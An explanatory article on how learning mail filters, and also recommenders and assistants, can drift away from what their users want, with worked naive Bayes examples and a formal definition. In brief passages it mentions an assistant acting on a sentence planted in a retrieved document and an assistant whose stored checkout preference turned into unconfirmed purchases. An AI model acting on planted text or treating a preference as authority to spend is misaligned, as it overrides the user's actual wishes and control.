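# Preference drift in mail filters and other systems that learn from a user's habits

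## How a mail filter learns from its user

A mail filter sorts incoming email into the inbox, a separate folder or the bin. The best-known kind is the spam filter. Many filters learn by adjusting a general model of junk mail to what people do with the messages they receive. The adjustment usually improves the sorting, but it can also lead a filter to put aside mail that its user would have kept. Recommendation feeds and chat assistants adjust to their users in a similar way. Preference drift is a growing gap between what such a system has learned to treat as wanted and what its user wants, caused by the system's own learning.

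A standard definition of spam comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations in which research groups run their systems on the same data. *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) defines spam as "unsolicited, unwanted email" sent indiscriminately, directly or indirectly, by a sender with no current relationship to the recipient. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) dropped the word "unsolicited" because not all unsolicited mail is spam. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham illustrates this with a neighbour who hears that he is looking for an old bicycle and writes to offer him one.

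A filter that learns from one person separates wanted mail from unwanted mail, which is a broader category than spam. Wanted mail is what a user would choose to receive if asked with full knowledge of it, whatever the user later does with it. Plenty of unwanted mail, such as a newsletter from a shop where the user once bought a lamp, is not spam by the TREC definition. Gray mail is mail that some users want and others call spam. A false positive is a wanted message that the filter treats as unwanted, and a false negative is an unwanted message that it lets through. False positives are usually more harmful.

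### From written rules to learned ones

The earliest filters used rules that people wrote by hand, which can block the wrong mail for reasons nobody foresaw. Cormack wrote one to stop a flood of bounced messages from a spam campaign that had forged his address. It blocked any message that quoted a "From" line containing his address but not his name. The rule stopped the flood, but it also blocked a foreign embassy's answer to his question about a visa application, because the embassy had quoted his inquiry and left out his name.

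Graham spent about six months writing his own rules. Filtering on the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives, but the last few per cent of spam was very hard to catch, and he lost more good mail each time he tightened the rules. Rules that a company ships to everybody did no better on someone else's mailbox. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, ran the 58 keyword patterns of Microsoft's Outlook 2000 over 1,099 messages that one of them had received. The patterns caught 53% of the spam, and about one in twenty of the messages they flagged was legitimate.

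The alternative to hand-built rules was to let a program derive the rule from examples. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) objected that hand-built rules require a skilled user who must keep retuning them as junk mail changes. Their filter used the words of a message and about 55 hand-picked signs, such as the phrase "FREE!" or the type of the sender's domain, to estimate the probability that the message was junk. It flagged a message only when that probability exceeded 99.9%. After training on 1,538 messages, it caught 98.3% of the junk among 251 later ones and flagged no legitimate mail.

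That result somewhat overstates the filter's accuracy. As Androutsopoulos and colleagues point out, the legitimate messages in the collection were ones that users had saved. Sahami and colleagues also tested the filter on all the mail one user had received over a year. It caught 80% of the junk, but nearly 8% of the messages it flagged were legitimate. This second test is probably the better guide to ordinary use, since people save only part of the mail they want.

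In his essay, Graham argued that each user should have a separate filter. He trained his on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones from his own mail, and it learned patterns that no general rule would contain. The word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, appeared often in his good mail and never in his spam, so it worked almost as a password for getting past the filter. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) reported that his filter had let through four of about 1,750 spam messages in a month. It had stopped five of roughly 7,740 legitimate messages, including a notice that something he had bought was on back order and a party reminder. Graham did not trust the resulting rate of 0.06% because the sample was so small.

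Webmail companies could learn from far more people at once. Rounthwaite, at Microsoft, described a collection of more than two million messages, sent to Hotmail accounts between April and June 2003, which about a hundred thousand volunteers had classified by hand. Other services with very large numbers of accounts trained their filters on the button for reporting spam, although many users rarely or never pressed it. A shared filter like this applies one model to everybody, so it can learn about a new spam campaign from the first people to receive it. It has less evidence about how one person's mail differs from everyone else's, which personal learning is meant to supply.

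### One message through the loop

Ana gets a weekly email notice from her child's primary school. She reads it, does what it asks, such as signing a form or putting a date in her calendar, and then deletes it. Her mail program has a filter that learns from her behaviour, including her deletions.

When a message arrives, the filter first turns it into features, which are properties it can count. Most features are words, but others describe where a word appears or how the message travelled. In Graham's 2003 filter, the word "free" indicated spam with a probability of 98% in a subject line but only 65% in the body. Features can also include the sender's address, the presence of an attachment or the hour of delivery.

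The filter then calculates a score for the message. The simplest common method is naive Bayes, which compares how often each feature has occurred in unwanted and in wanted mail. Suppose Ana's filter has 1,000 past messages labeled "unwanted" and 1,000 labeled "wanted" (a label is the mark attached to a message when the filter learns from it). This week's notice is about free flu vaccinations for pupils on Friday. To keep the calculation short, the filter uses only three words from the notice, and the counts are invented.

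| Word | Unwanted messages containing it (of 1,000) | Wanted messages containing it (of 1,000) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 200 | 40 | 5 |
| Friday | 50 | 100 | 1/2 |
| pupils | 5 | 50 | 1/10 |

Before the filter looks at any words, the odds that a message is unwanted are 1,000 to 1,000, or 1. Naive Bayes multiplies these odds by the ratio for each word:

1 × 5 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/4

Odds of one to four correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + 4), so the notice scores 0.2. In general form, with P(word | unwanted) for the share of unwanted messages that contain a word:

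odds(unwanted | words) = odds(unwanted) × P(word 1 | unwanted)/P(word 1 | wanted) × P(word 2 | unwanted)/P(word 2 | wanted) × …

A word that has appeared in only one of the two classes of mail would make this product zero or force a division by zero, so designers add a small number, typically one, to both counts.

The method is naive because it treats the words as independent pieces of evidence within each class, which they rarely are. Cormack's example is "sildenafil", which appears far more often in messages that also contain "Viagra", the brand name of the same drug. Naive Bayes counts both words in full, and this double counting pushes its scores toward 0 and 1. Cormack concludes that such filters sort mail adequately even though their probabilities are far from accurate. Logistic regression, the other common method, also gives each word a weight, but it fits all the weights together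 to the past labels, so words that occur together split the weight between them.

The filter then compares the score with a threshold. Graham set his at 0.9, so Ana's notice, which scored 0.2, goes to the inbox. If it had scored 0.95, the filter would have moved it to quarantine, a folder of suspected spam from which the user can recover messages. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. The choice of threshold matters even more because, in Cormack's description of ordinary use, people read the inbox regularly and the quarantine irregularly or never. Graham noticed that good filters make this worse, since a user who has never found anything of value in the spam folder has little reason to open it.

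### From an action to a label

A mail filter learns by turning the user's actions into labels. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as pressing "not spam" or dragging a message out of quarantine. Implicit feedback is ordinary behaviour, such as opening or deleting a message, that the system treats as a judgement.

Explicit feedback has a fairly clear meaning, but it is incomplete even when the user makes an effort. One of the mailboxes in the TREC tests belonged to a man Cormack and Lynam call Mr. X. He received 49,086 messages between August 2003 and March 2004, and he reported the mistakes he noticed to his filter. The researchers then ran several filters over the resulting record and reviewed every disagreement. They found 421 spam messages still labeled as good mail and eight good messages labeled as spam.

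Users give implicit feedback all day without extra effort. Microsoft's *Use Clutter to sort low-priority messages in Outlook on the web* describes Clutter, a feature that learns from this feedback. Clutter estimates what a user does not usually read, using signs such as the sender, whether the user has taken part in the conversation and whether anyone else received the message. Similar messages then skip the inbox and go to a separate folder. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft turns on Clutter to keep your inbox clean*, what the feature learns from one user applies only to that user. Clutter also takes explicit feedback, and Microsoft's *Use Clutter to sort low-priority messages in Outlook* advises people to speed up the learning by moving messages to the folder by hand. ITPro Today's *FAQ* gives June 2015 as the date from which Clutter would be on for all mailboxes unless a user or an administrator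 turned it off.

A filter's designer decides how each user action counts. Graham proposed that every mail program should have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. Whatever the user deleted as spam would go into the spam collection, and everything else, including ordinary deletions, would count as good mail. Under that scheme, Ana's deletion of the school notice counts slightly in its favour, though another designer might count the same keystroke against it. Graham also used his own deletion habits to classify mail. Two of his five false positives were company newsletters he had never asked for, but he counted them as wanted because he had not been deleting them as spam.

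Once the message has a label, the filter updates its weights. In naive Bayes, this means adding one to some counters. If the flu notice is labeled wanted, the number of wanted messages rises to 1,001 and the wanted count for each of the notice's three words rises by one. An identical notice would then score about 0.19 instead of 0.20. If the flu notice is labeled unwanted, an identical notice would score about 0.23. The second change is larger mainly because "pupils" had occurred in only five unwanted messages, so a sixth makes a noticeable difference.

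With logistic regression, the filter makes a larger correction when its score is further from the user's label. It subtracts the score from the label (1 for unwanted, 0 for wanted), multiplies the difference by a small constant called the learning rate, and adds the result to the weight of every word in the message. If a notice scored 0.2, the label "unwanted" raises each weight by 0.8 times the learning rate, while "wanted" lowers it by 0.2 times the rate. Cormack notes that applying this step only to the newest message is enough in practice, so the filter can discard old messages and keep only the weights.

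This kind of learning, in which the model changes with each message that arrives, is called online learning. The main reason for using it is that mail changes over time, so a filter with fixed weights would become outdated. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, tracked the words in one archive of spam through the weeks of 2002 and found that terms such as "Lagos" and "beneficiary" became common with a particular fraud and then faded. The proportion of spam also varies. Over one month of another person's mail, it ranged from 32% to 90% of a day's messages.

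The TREC organisers also used online learning when they tested filters in 2005. Their software presented the messages in order of arrival and gave the filter the correct label immediately after it classified each one. This is a sensible way to compare 53 filters under equal conditions, but it greatly simplifies real use by assuming that the user judges every message immediately and almost without error. Ana has never pressed "spam" or "not spam" on a school notice, so the filter has to rely on what she does as she reads her mail.

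For the first few months, the notices reach Ana's inbox every week. Then they stop appearing there, although the school still sends them to the same address and Ana still wants them as much as she did in the first week.

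## What counts as preference drift

Preference drift would explain why the school's notices no longer reach Ana's inbox, but so would other changes. The school might have moved to a mailing service whose messages resemble advertising, which even a filter that had learned nothing from Ana could misfile. If her child had changed schools, she might no longer want the notices, and the filter would be right to remove them. An exact definition has to distinguish between what the user wants, what mail arrives, and what the system has learned.

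### The gap and its causes

Let V(t) be the user's wants at time t, with a value of 1 for each message that could arrive and would be wanted, and 0 for each that would be unwanted. M(t) is what the system has learned about those wants, with a value of 1 for each message the filter would deliver to the inbox at time t and 0 for each it would put elsewhere. The gap is the share of arriving messages on which V(t) and M(t) differ. A wanted school notice that the filter keeps out of the inbox (V = 1, M = 0) is a false positive, and an unwanted advertisement that it delivers there (V = 0, M = 1) is a false negative.

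The gap can grow for reasons that have nothing to do with learning, so the definition needs a comparison. Suppose Ana's mail provider had copied her filter in January, switched off learning in the copy, and run it in June on the same messages as the filter she actually uses. Write G(M(t), t) for the gap of the filter in use at time t, and G(M(0), t) for the gap of the January copy on the same mail. The growth of the gap since January then has two parts:

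growth = G(M(t), t) − G(M(0), 0) = learning + circumstances

learning = G(M(t), t) − G(M(0), t)

circumstances = G(M(0), t) − G(M(0), 0)

Preference drift occurs when the learning part is greater than zero. The user would then be better off with the old copy.

In a hypothetical example, Ana's filter misfiles 10 of 500 messages in January and 20 of 500 in June, so its error rate rises from 2% to 4%. A copy of the filter saved in January misfiles 14 of the same June messages, or 2.8%. Changed circumstances therefore account for 0.8 percentage points of the increase, and learning accounts for the other 1.2.

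The total number of errors can hide drift. If the filter in use had misfiled only 10 of the June messages, learning would have helped Ana overall. Yet four of those 10 might be school notices that the January copy would have delivered. The comparison is therefore worth making separately for false positives, and for particular senders with enough mail.

In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) repeatedly tested a logistic regression filter on two people's mailboxes. For each mailbox, they used the same month of mail with the same labels and changed only the age of the training messages. In one mailbox, pairing recent spam with wanted mail only a month or two older sharply increased errors on wanted mail, while errors on spam almost vanished. The filter had picked up dates, server names and other traces of time, and was separating new mail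 from old. Removing those traces prevented most of the damage. In the other mailbox, however, updating the filter with spam alone still made it worse at recognising wanted mail. All the labels were meant to be correct, so accurate feedback can also cause drift if it covers only one kind of mail.

For recommendation systems, the nearest equivalent is a simulation in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017). It gave 100 simulated users fixed tastes and compared their choices with those they would make under ideal recommendations. When the systems were trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly too alike and then returned to the ideal level. When the systems were retrained at every step on choices that earlier recommendations had influenced, every system except one that recommended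 at random made similar users' choices more alike than their tastes warranted. The excess grew with each cycle and brought no matching gain for the users. Since tastes could not change, the system had to be the cause. The comparison is imperfect because the systems trained once started with 50 rounds of data and the retrained ones with ten. The simulation also measured what users chose, which is only an indirect sign of the gap between V and M.

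### Changes that look the same from outside

When people change jobs, take up hobbies or lose interest in things, V(t) changes, and a filter that doesn't keep up will make more mistakes. Martins da Cruz and Cormack found an example in one of their mailboxes. Of 60 wanted messages that the filter misfiled in one run, 26 were newsletters from news organisations such as CNN, and the researchers traced them to the month the owner subscribed.

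When a user's interests change, a learning system usually adjusts with a delay. *PREFER* (2026), which concerns software that summarises product reviews for individual readers, includes a simulation in which a reader's true interest moves gradually from one aspect of a product to another. The learned estimate lags behind because feedback arrives only after each interaction. A frozen copy of the system would not have adjusted at all. The lag is not preference drift as long as learning brings the system closer to the reader's true interest than the frozen copy is.

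The mail can also change while the user's preferences stay the same, and this is the sense of concept drift that matters for Ana's filter. Fawcett describes several forms of it. In April 2003, a burst of spam advertised playing cards that showed "Iraq's Most Wanted", and the words peculiar to it soon lost most of their value as evidence. The word "christmas" became much more common late in the year. Spammers also altered their messages to get past filters, for instance by putting punctuation inside words or adding harmless vocabulary.

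The filtering literature uses "concept drift" more broadly. In *Applying lazy learning algorithms to tackle concept drift in spam filtering*, Fdez-Riverola, Iglesias and colleagues (2007) apply it both to changes in spammers' tactics and to changes in a user's mail because of a new job or hobby. They use "virtual concept drift" for cases where the mix of incoming data changes and the model has to change with it. Both terms describe problems that originate outside the system.

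Concept drift can still cause preference drift. If a fraudster imitated the school's notices and Ana reported the fakes, the filter would learn from correct labels that words such as "pupils" are suspicious. It might then remove the real notices too. The January copy would have delivered them, so the learning part is above zero for this sender.

Finally, the system may change the user, which is induced preference change. The gap between V and M may not show whether this has happened. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated users whose interest in an item grew when they clicked on it and shrank when they did not (for some items, the reverse). A recommender with perfect knowledge of those interests drove them to extremes faster than recommenders that had to learn them. V and M matched throughout for that recommender, so there was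 no preference drift. A system can also change what users do without changing what they want. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who click less to keep their opinions from shifting.

One new piece of behaviour rarely settles which of these changes has happened. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has recorded a user's preference for detailed technical explanations and then reads a sentence asking for short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may be sarcastic. Someone else may have planted the sentence in a document that the assistant retrieved. The evidence in that single turn is the same in every case, so telling the cases apart takes other observations. For a mail filter, three such observations would be enough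 to distinguish most cases.

| What has happened | The user judges saved messages again | Today's filter sorts the saved messages again | Similar users have filters that do not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference drift | Same answers | More errors than before | Their filters do not develop these errors |
| The user's wants changed | Different answers | Verdicts follow the new wants or lag behind | Their wants change in similar ways |
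| The mail changed | Same answers | Few new errors | New mail causes errors for them too |
| The system changed the user | Different answers, or the same answers with different conduct | No fixed pattern | Their wants or conduct do not change in this way |

Asking Ana again about old school notices shows whether her wants have changed. Running the same notices through today's filter then separates preference drift from a change in the mail, because any difference in how they are sorted must come from the filter. Recognising a change that the system itself caused requires a comparison with other users, because Ana might have lost interest in the notices anyway, and her own history cannot show what she would have wanted under a different filter. The comparison can also reveal a change in her behaviour alone, which her answers would not show.

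These checks require saved mail, including messages the filter removed, and a user willing to judge it. A provider that keeps only the filter's weights and a log of clicks cannot run them.

### Other meanings of the term

In most recent papers that mention preference drift, the term means a change in what the user wants. *ODIN* (2025) describes someone who first uses "total sales" to mean gross sales and later uses it to mean final sales. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) considers people whose judgements of a language model's answers change under outside influences. Training that ignores the dates of those judgements treats the change as noise, so the researchers give older judgements less weight. *PEARL* (2026) simulates drift by reversing the preferences of some of its users.

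The remedy depends on which meaning applies. If Ana's wants have changed, giving more weight to her recent behaviour should help, but if her filter is misreading her deletions, the same adjustment would make it go wrong faster.

*Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Gan and Dong, 2026) uses the term in another sense. Gan and Dong gave three language models users' viewing or listening histories and asked for recommendations, then repeated each request with one added sentence that stated the user's age, gender or both. On average, the lists changed more than when the researchers only reworded the request. They also moved toward items popular with the named group, in all six combinations of model and dataset. Neither the user's wants nor the model's weights changed between the two requests, so this is not preference drift in the sense defined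 above, though it could serve a user badly.

Related terms describe changes in a model's own behaviour. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses "context drift" for answers that gradually depart from a user's original instructions during a conversation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memory, uses another name for a case closer to Ana's. An assistant stores a user's preference for fast checkout, and after many routine purchases that preference has turned into permission to buy without confirmation. The user never gave that permission. This case meets the definition because the assistant's own updates have moved its record away from what the user wants.

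### Hard cases

Suppose Ana's filter begins to remove a local theatre's monthly newsletter, and after half a year she has stopped missing it. We can infer little about V(t) from this, because V(t) depends on what she would choose if she saw the issues. If she looks through them and wishes she had received them, the filter is still making an error every month. If she finds that she no longer cares about the theatre, the gap between her wants and the filter's decisions has closed, but only because her wants changed. The issues removed while she still cared were still false positives. The removal may also have caused her loss of interest, which we could test by comparing her with readers who kept receiving the newsletter.

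V(t) as written also cannot express a preference about quantity, because it judges each message on its own. Ana may find sixty messages a day too many and want only thirty, without wanting fewer from the school. Chaney and colleagues acknowledge a similar simplification in their simulation, which gives every item a fixed value although a varied collection is probably more useful than a set of near-copies. To express a preference about quantity, V(t) has to identify acceptable sets of messages from a day's mail. If every set of thirty that Ana would accept includes the school notice, removing it is an error even if the filter keeps exactly thirty messages. If she wants one message a week from a shop that writes daily, any of the seven may do. In a related provision, Hossain and colleagues let their assistant's memory limit a preference to a particular setting instead of replacing it.

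A filter that is wrong from the first day and never changes is bad, but it has not drifted. The keyword patterns in Outlook 2000 learned nothing from the user, so learning contributed nothing to the gap, however much mail a person lost. Changing how the filter interpreted deletions would not have helped, because it did not interpret them. A filter that can learn but never corrects an error it started with has not drifted either, because its fault is learning too little.

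The hardest case is a user whose considered wishes conflict with her daily conduct. Suppose Ana subscribes to a series of long essays, insists that she wants to keep up with it, and deletes every issue unread for a year. To judge the next issue with full knowledge, she would have to know that she will probably not read it. Knowing this, she might cancel the subscription, or she might keep it because she likes having the chance to read the essays. Either answer would determine V(t), which her deletions alone cannot do. But she may say yes on a quiet Sunday and no on a busy Monday, with equal conviction. V(t) then has no definite value for the essays, and neither delivering nor removing them should be called drift. The definition works only when the user's answer is reasonably stable.

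### Whether wants are anything beyond conduct

So far we have assumed that Ana's behavior can misrepresent what she wants. Someone who holds a strict version of what economists call revealed preference would deny this. On this view, wanting a message is just treating it in certain ways, such as opening or keeping it. Ana deletes every school notice, so a filter that predicts her deletions has captured all there is to know about whether she wants them, and it cannot drift as long as its predictions hold.

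Much research proceeds as if this were true. *MEMOIR* (2026), a study of recommendations based on Amazon reviews, measures changing preferences by the categories a person engages with, the variation in their ratings and the share of items new to them. The objection also raises a fair question about why Ana's answers to questions about old messages should count for more than her deletions, since both are conduct. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) concedes that there is no ground truth for human preferences, and relies on how well its model predicts behaviour. It still keeps preferences separate from behaviour in the model, arguing that measuring behaviour alone would lose the structure behind it.

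Even someone who thinks that wants are nothing beyond conduct should accept that a filter can drift, since it learns from only a small part of what people do. Users also recover messages from quarantine and complain when they find that something is missing. Fawcett cites the technical head of the filtering company BrightMail, who argued that removing even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of a filter because people have to start checking the spam folder. If Ana drags a notice back into her inbox and writes an angry message to her provider, that is conduct too, so a filter that matches her deletions perfectly has still failed to match her conduct as a whole.

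The reply does not say how to weigh one kind of conduct against another. Ana may delete a hundred notices and recover one, and the count does not show which action better reflects what she wants. The choice can also be abused, because almost any behaviour will support a convenient reading. In an example from *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a user repeatedly refuses to write a report but keeps talking to an assistant, which treats this as a sign that the user would rather finish the report before resting.

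The reply also does not cover losses that nobody notices. If Ana does not know that the school sent a notice, she cannot recover it or complain to her provider. A defender of the objection could say that she would have recovered it if she had seen it, but that appeals to what she would do with fuller knowledge, which is very close to the definition of wanted mail. The remaining disagreement is about whether recorded behaviour can ever show what she would have done, and there are formal limits on how far it can.

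## What deleting a message says about its value

Ana deletes every notice the school sends, so a filter that learns from deletions collects new evidence each week that she does not want the school's mail. The filter's design depends on two assumptions, and either can be false while the other is true. The first is that if Ana deleted a notice, she did not want it. The second is that if she did not want that notice, she does not want others like it.

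Large mail providers rely on this kind of inference. In Twilio's *Ask the Expert*, Clea Moore, a product manager at Yahoo Mail, lists spam complaints and deleting mail unread as negative signals about a sender. She adds that users' actions count much more than a message's content or subject line.

### Why people delete mail they wanted

A user may delete a message that was worth receiving. Ana, for example, no longer needs a login code after a minute, a delivery notice after the parcel arrives, or an email announcing a school trip after she has copied the date into her calendar. She deletes all three, although receiving each of them left her better off. She also deletes an advertisement for roof repairs, which never had any value for her because she rents a flat. A log of her deletions would show the same entry for all four messages.

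A wanted message can lose its value when a newer one replaces it, as when an airline changes a gate twice in an hour. A user may also delete a letter from a clinic because it is too private to leave on a shared computer, or a relative's holiday photos because they take up too much space and are already saved elsewhere.

Many people also delete mail routinely. Parast (2025), a statistician, wrote a column in praise of deleting email, a skill she says went against her instincts. A post on Microsoft's Windows Experience Blog describes a type of Hotmail user, the "deleter", who deletes more than 8,500 messages a year, or about 23 a day. Over a quarter of those are deleted unread, which suggests deleters open most of what they delete.

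People may delete a message unread because it came at the wrong time. Digital Commerce 360 reported that people deleted 20% of pet retailers' emails before reading them in 2018, up from 14% the year before. One explanation it quotes is that subscribers who aren't planning to buy anything delete such emails to clear their inboxes. These subscribers may want the same shop's mail again when they run low on dog food.

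A subscription is no better a guide to what people want. According to *Unsubscription* (2018), machines generate more than 90% of the mail that is not spam, and users signed up for nearly 95% of this mail themselves. Yet they would prefer not to receive much of it. Filter designers therefore have good reason to look for evidence in what people do with these messages after they arrive.

### From one message to its kind

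Even if Ana did not want the message she deleted, she may still want other mail from the same sender. If she has two children at the same school, for example, she may get two copies of every notice and delete one unread, but still want the school's notices. Conversely, when she leaves a gym, she wants the email that confirms her cancellation but no further mail from the gym.

The inference also depends on what counts as a similar message. Ana may delete the school's lunch menu because her children take packed lunches. Her deletion does not show whether she wants to avoid only lunch menus, all announcements about food or everything the school sends. In practice, this depends on how the filter weights different features of a message. If it gives the sender's address a lot of weight, the deletion counts against all mail from the school. If it gives more weight to words, the deletion counts against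 any message about pupils, including one from the parents' association.

*Marked for deletion* (Dabbish, Venolia and Cadiz, 2003) reports that, after allowing for differences between owners, the best predictors of whether an owner would delete a message were how many messages the owner had sent to the sender, how many the owner had received from the sender, whether the sender belonged to the same organisation, and how many people received the message. Ana hardly ever writes to the school or to a shop, both write to her often from outside her workplace, and both send the same message to hundreds of people. A filter that learned from her deletions using only these properties would therefore treat the school and the shop much alike.

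Sometimes a message does not contain enough information to tell what kind of mail it is. *Measure Before You Train* (2026) compared eleven systems on 231 human-labeled emails from one person's inbox. A generative language model could only partly determine the sender's relationship to the inbox's owner from a single message. The owner's contacts identified the relationship almost perfectly when they included the sender.

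### How much one deletion should count

The weight that a deletion deserves depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the deletion is if the message is unwanted than if it is wanted. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Ana deletes 90% of the unwanted messages she receives and 60% of the wanted ones. The likelihood ratio of a deletion is then

0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

The filter gave the flu notice a 20% probability of being unwanted, which corresponds to odds of 0.25. After Ana deletes it, the odds and the probability become

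0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375

0.375 / (1 + 0.375) ≈ 0.27

One deletion should therefore raise the suspicion from 20% to about 27%. A filter that labels the message "unwanted" learns from it as though the suspicion were 100%.

Now suppose that the school sends twenty notices, that Ana either wants all of them or none, and that she deletes every one. If the filter's designer treats the deletions as independent, their ratios multiply:

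0.25 × 1.5²⁰ ≈ 831

Odds of 831 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 99.9%. Nine deletions would be enough to pass Graham's threshold of 0.9, and the school sends a notice every week.

This multiplication is valid only if Ana makes a fresh decision each time, so that one deletion doesn't help predict the next once we know whether she wants the notices. But she routinely reads the school's mail, acts on it and deletes it. Suppose she always deletes mail from 90% of unwanted senders and 60% of wanted senders, and never deletes mail from the rest. Her first deletion then shows that she always deletes this sender's mail, so the other nineteen were certain to follow. The probability of twenty deletions is 0.9 if the sender is unwanted and 0.6 if it is wanted. The likelihood ratio is still 1.5 and the suspicion still 27%, so twenty deletions provide no more evidence than one. Naive Bayes overcounts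 evidence in the same way when words tend to occur together.

Most people probably fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a few fixed habits greatly limit what repeated deletions can show. Suppose Ana always deletes mail from one in ten of the senders she wants to hear from and decides case by case for the rest. The probability of a long run of deletions is then at least 0.1 if the sender is wanted and at most 1 if the sender is unwanted, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10. If the initial probability that a sender is unwanted is 20%, it cannot rise above about 71%, however many of the sender's notices she deletes.

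Keeping a message is also evidence. With the original figures, Ana keeps 10% of unwanted messages and 40% of wanted ones, so keeping has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Both ratios depend on how freely a person deletes, as these invented users show.

| User | Share of unwanted mail deleted | Share of wanted mail deleted | Likelihood ratio of deleting | Likelihood ratio of keeping | A 20% suspicion after one deletion |
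|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom deletes | 20% | 5% | 4 | 0.84 | 50% |
| Ana | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Deletes almost everything | 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 0.33 | 20% |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the action carries no information. If someone seldom deletes messages, a deletion is fairly strong evidence, but keeping a message means very little. This pattern may be common among office workers. In *Deletion Considered Harmful*, Englefield and Beale (2025) found that 51 knowledge workers used deletion consistently less than other ways of managing their files and messages, such as filing. Such people may leave mail in the inbox only because they never got round to deleting it.

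### Deletion compared with other actions

A filter can learn more from a deletion if it also records whether the user read the message first. For example, the 90% of unwanted messages that Ana deletes might consist of 70% deleted unread and 20% deleted after reading, and the 60% of wanted messages she deletes might consist of 10% deleted unread and 50% deleted after reading. Deleting a message unread would then have a likelihood ratio of 7, which raises a 20% probability that the message is unwanted to 64%. Deleting it after reading would have a ratio of 0.4, which lowers the same probability to 9%. With these figures, a filter that treats all deletions alike would raise the probability each time Ana read a message and then deleted it, when it should lower it.

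Real mail programs cannot always detect whether somebody has read a message. Ana can get everything she needs from a subject line such as "School closed today", or from a login code shown in a phone notification, and then delete the message unopened. A program may also mark a message as read when the user has only clicked past it on the way to another.

When a user deletes a message matters too. *Characterizing and Predicting Email Deferral Behavior* (Sarrafzadeh, Awadallah and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 15 people at Microsoft and two weeks of Outlook logs from May 2018, covering 40,000 people who used it for work. It counts a message as deferred if the user read it in one session and answered or forwarded it only in a later one. Users presumably wanted most of their deferred messages, yet they deleted 10.8% of them, compared with 17.1% of other messages. The ratio between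 these rates is about 1.6, close to the invented ratio of 1.5, but the other messages included plenty of wanted mail, so the ratio for unwanted mail is probably higher.

Sarrafzadeh and colleagues also separated the first reading of a message from later visits. During the first reading, users deleted 0.4% of the messages they would later answer or forward and 12.1% of the others. Part of this difference follows from how the groups are defined, since people seldom answer a message they have already deleted. On later visits, users deleted 5.4% of the messages in each group, so deletion at that stage did not distinguish the messages people had put off answering from the rest.

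When a user selects forty messages and deletes them all at once, the log may contain forty deletions, but the user has made one decision, perhaps only that everything from last month can go. Counting the deletions separately repeats the error with the twenty school notices and spreads it across many senders.

Archiving a message removes it from the inbox but keeps a copy. Like deleting after reading, it often means that the user has finished with the message. In the same Outlook logs, users moved 1.5% of deferred messages to another folder at first reading and 8.6% when they returned to them, which fits what some interviewees said they did with finished mail. Archiving is better evidence than deletion that the user valued the message, because she chose to keep it. But one user may archive finished mail and another delete it, even if they value it equally.

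Ignoring a message is even weaker evidence, because it can reflect the user's workload or habits as easily as the message itself. A YouGov survey found that American adults had a mean of 500 unread emails but a median of five, so a minority with large backlogs accounted for most of the unread mail. CMSWire's *Keep Your Head Above the Email Floodwaters* reports that people answered 25% of their messages when few were arriving, but 5% when they received about 100 a day. Even mail that people deliberately set aside often gets no response. Users in the Outlook study later replied to or forwarded only about 14% of the messages they had flagged or marked as unread.

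A spam report is explicit feedback and comes closest to supporting both assumptions behind the filter's learning, because the user is rejecting the message and asking for protection from others like it. The report can still mislead a filter that many people share. If Ana reports a shop's newsletter because the spam button is quicker to find than the unsubscribe link, the filter learns correctly that she doesn't want it but may wrongly remove it from the inboxes of people who do.

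### What Outlook's logs show

A much larger study, *Evaluating User Actions as a Proxy for Email Significance* (Alrashed, Lee and colleagues, 2019), examined how closely people's actions on a message match its significance, meaning how far the recipient considers it worth attention. The study began with two samples of Outlook logs, one of about 17 billion messages from 500 million users of personal accounts and the other of 8 billion messages from 170 million users of work accounts. The logs recorded actions and times but none of the text.

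Outlook sorts mail into a "Focused" tab and an "Other" tab, and users can move messages between them. Alrashed and colleagues treated a move to "Focused" as a sign that the message was important and a move to "Other" as a sign that it was not. Users' actions on the two groups differed clearly, and the researchers suggest that deletion may indicate low importance. However, this comparison covers only messages that users chose to move.

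The researchers also surveyed 118 users of personal accounts, who gave 5,774 ratings, and 24 users of work accounts, who gave 560. Each participant saw messages picked at random from the latest 200 in their mailbox and rated how significant each had been when they first read it, on a five-point scale from "insignificant" to "extremely significant". Asking about the first reading was a good choice, because a login code can be rated highly even though it is useless by the time of the survey.

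In personal mail, people deleted messages more often when they were less significant and opened attachments more often when they were more significant. Replying had little to do with significance in personal mail, but at work people replied more often to more significant messages. People read personal messages at similar rates at every level of significance, whether for more or less than two seconds. This casts some doubt on the invented figures in which reading before deleting made a large difference, although the survey result concerns reading in general, not reading followed by deletion.

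To combine a message's actions into one score, Alrashed and colleagues gave each type of action a weight and added the weights up:

score = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

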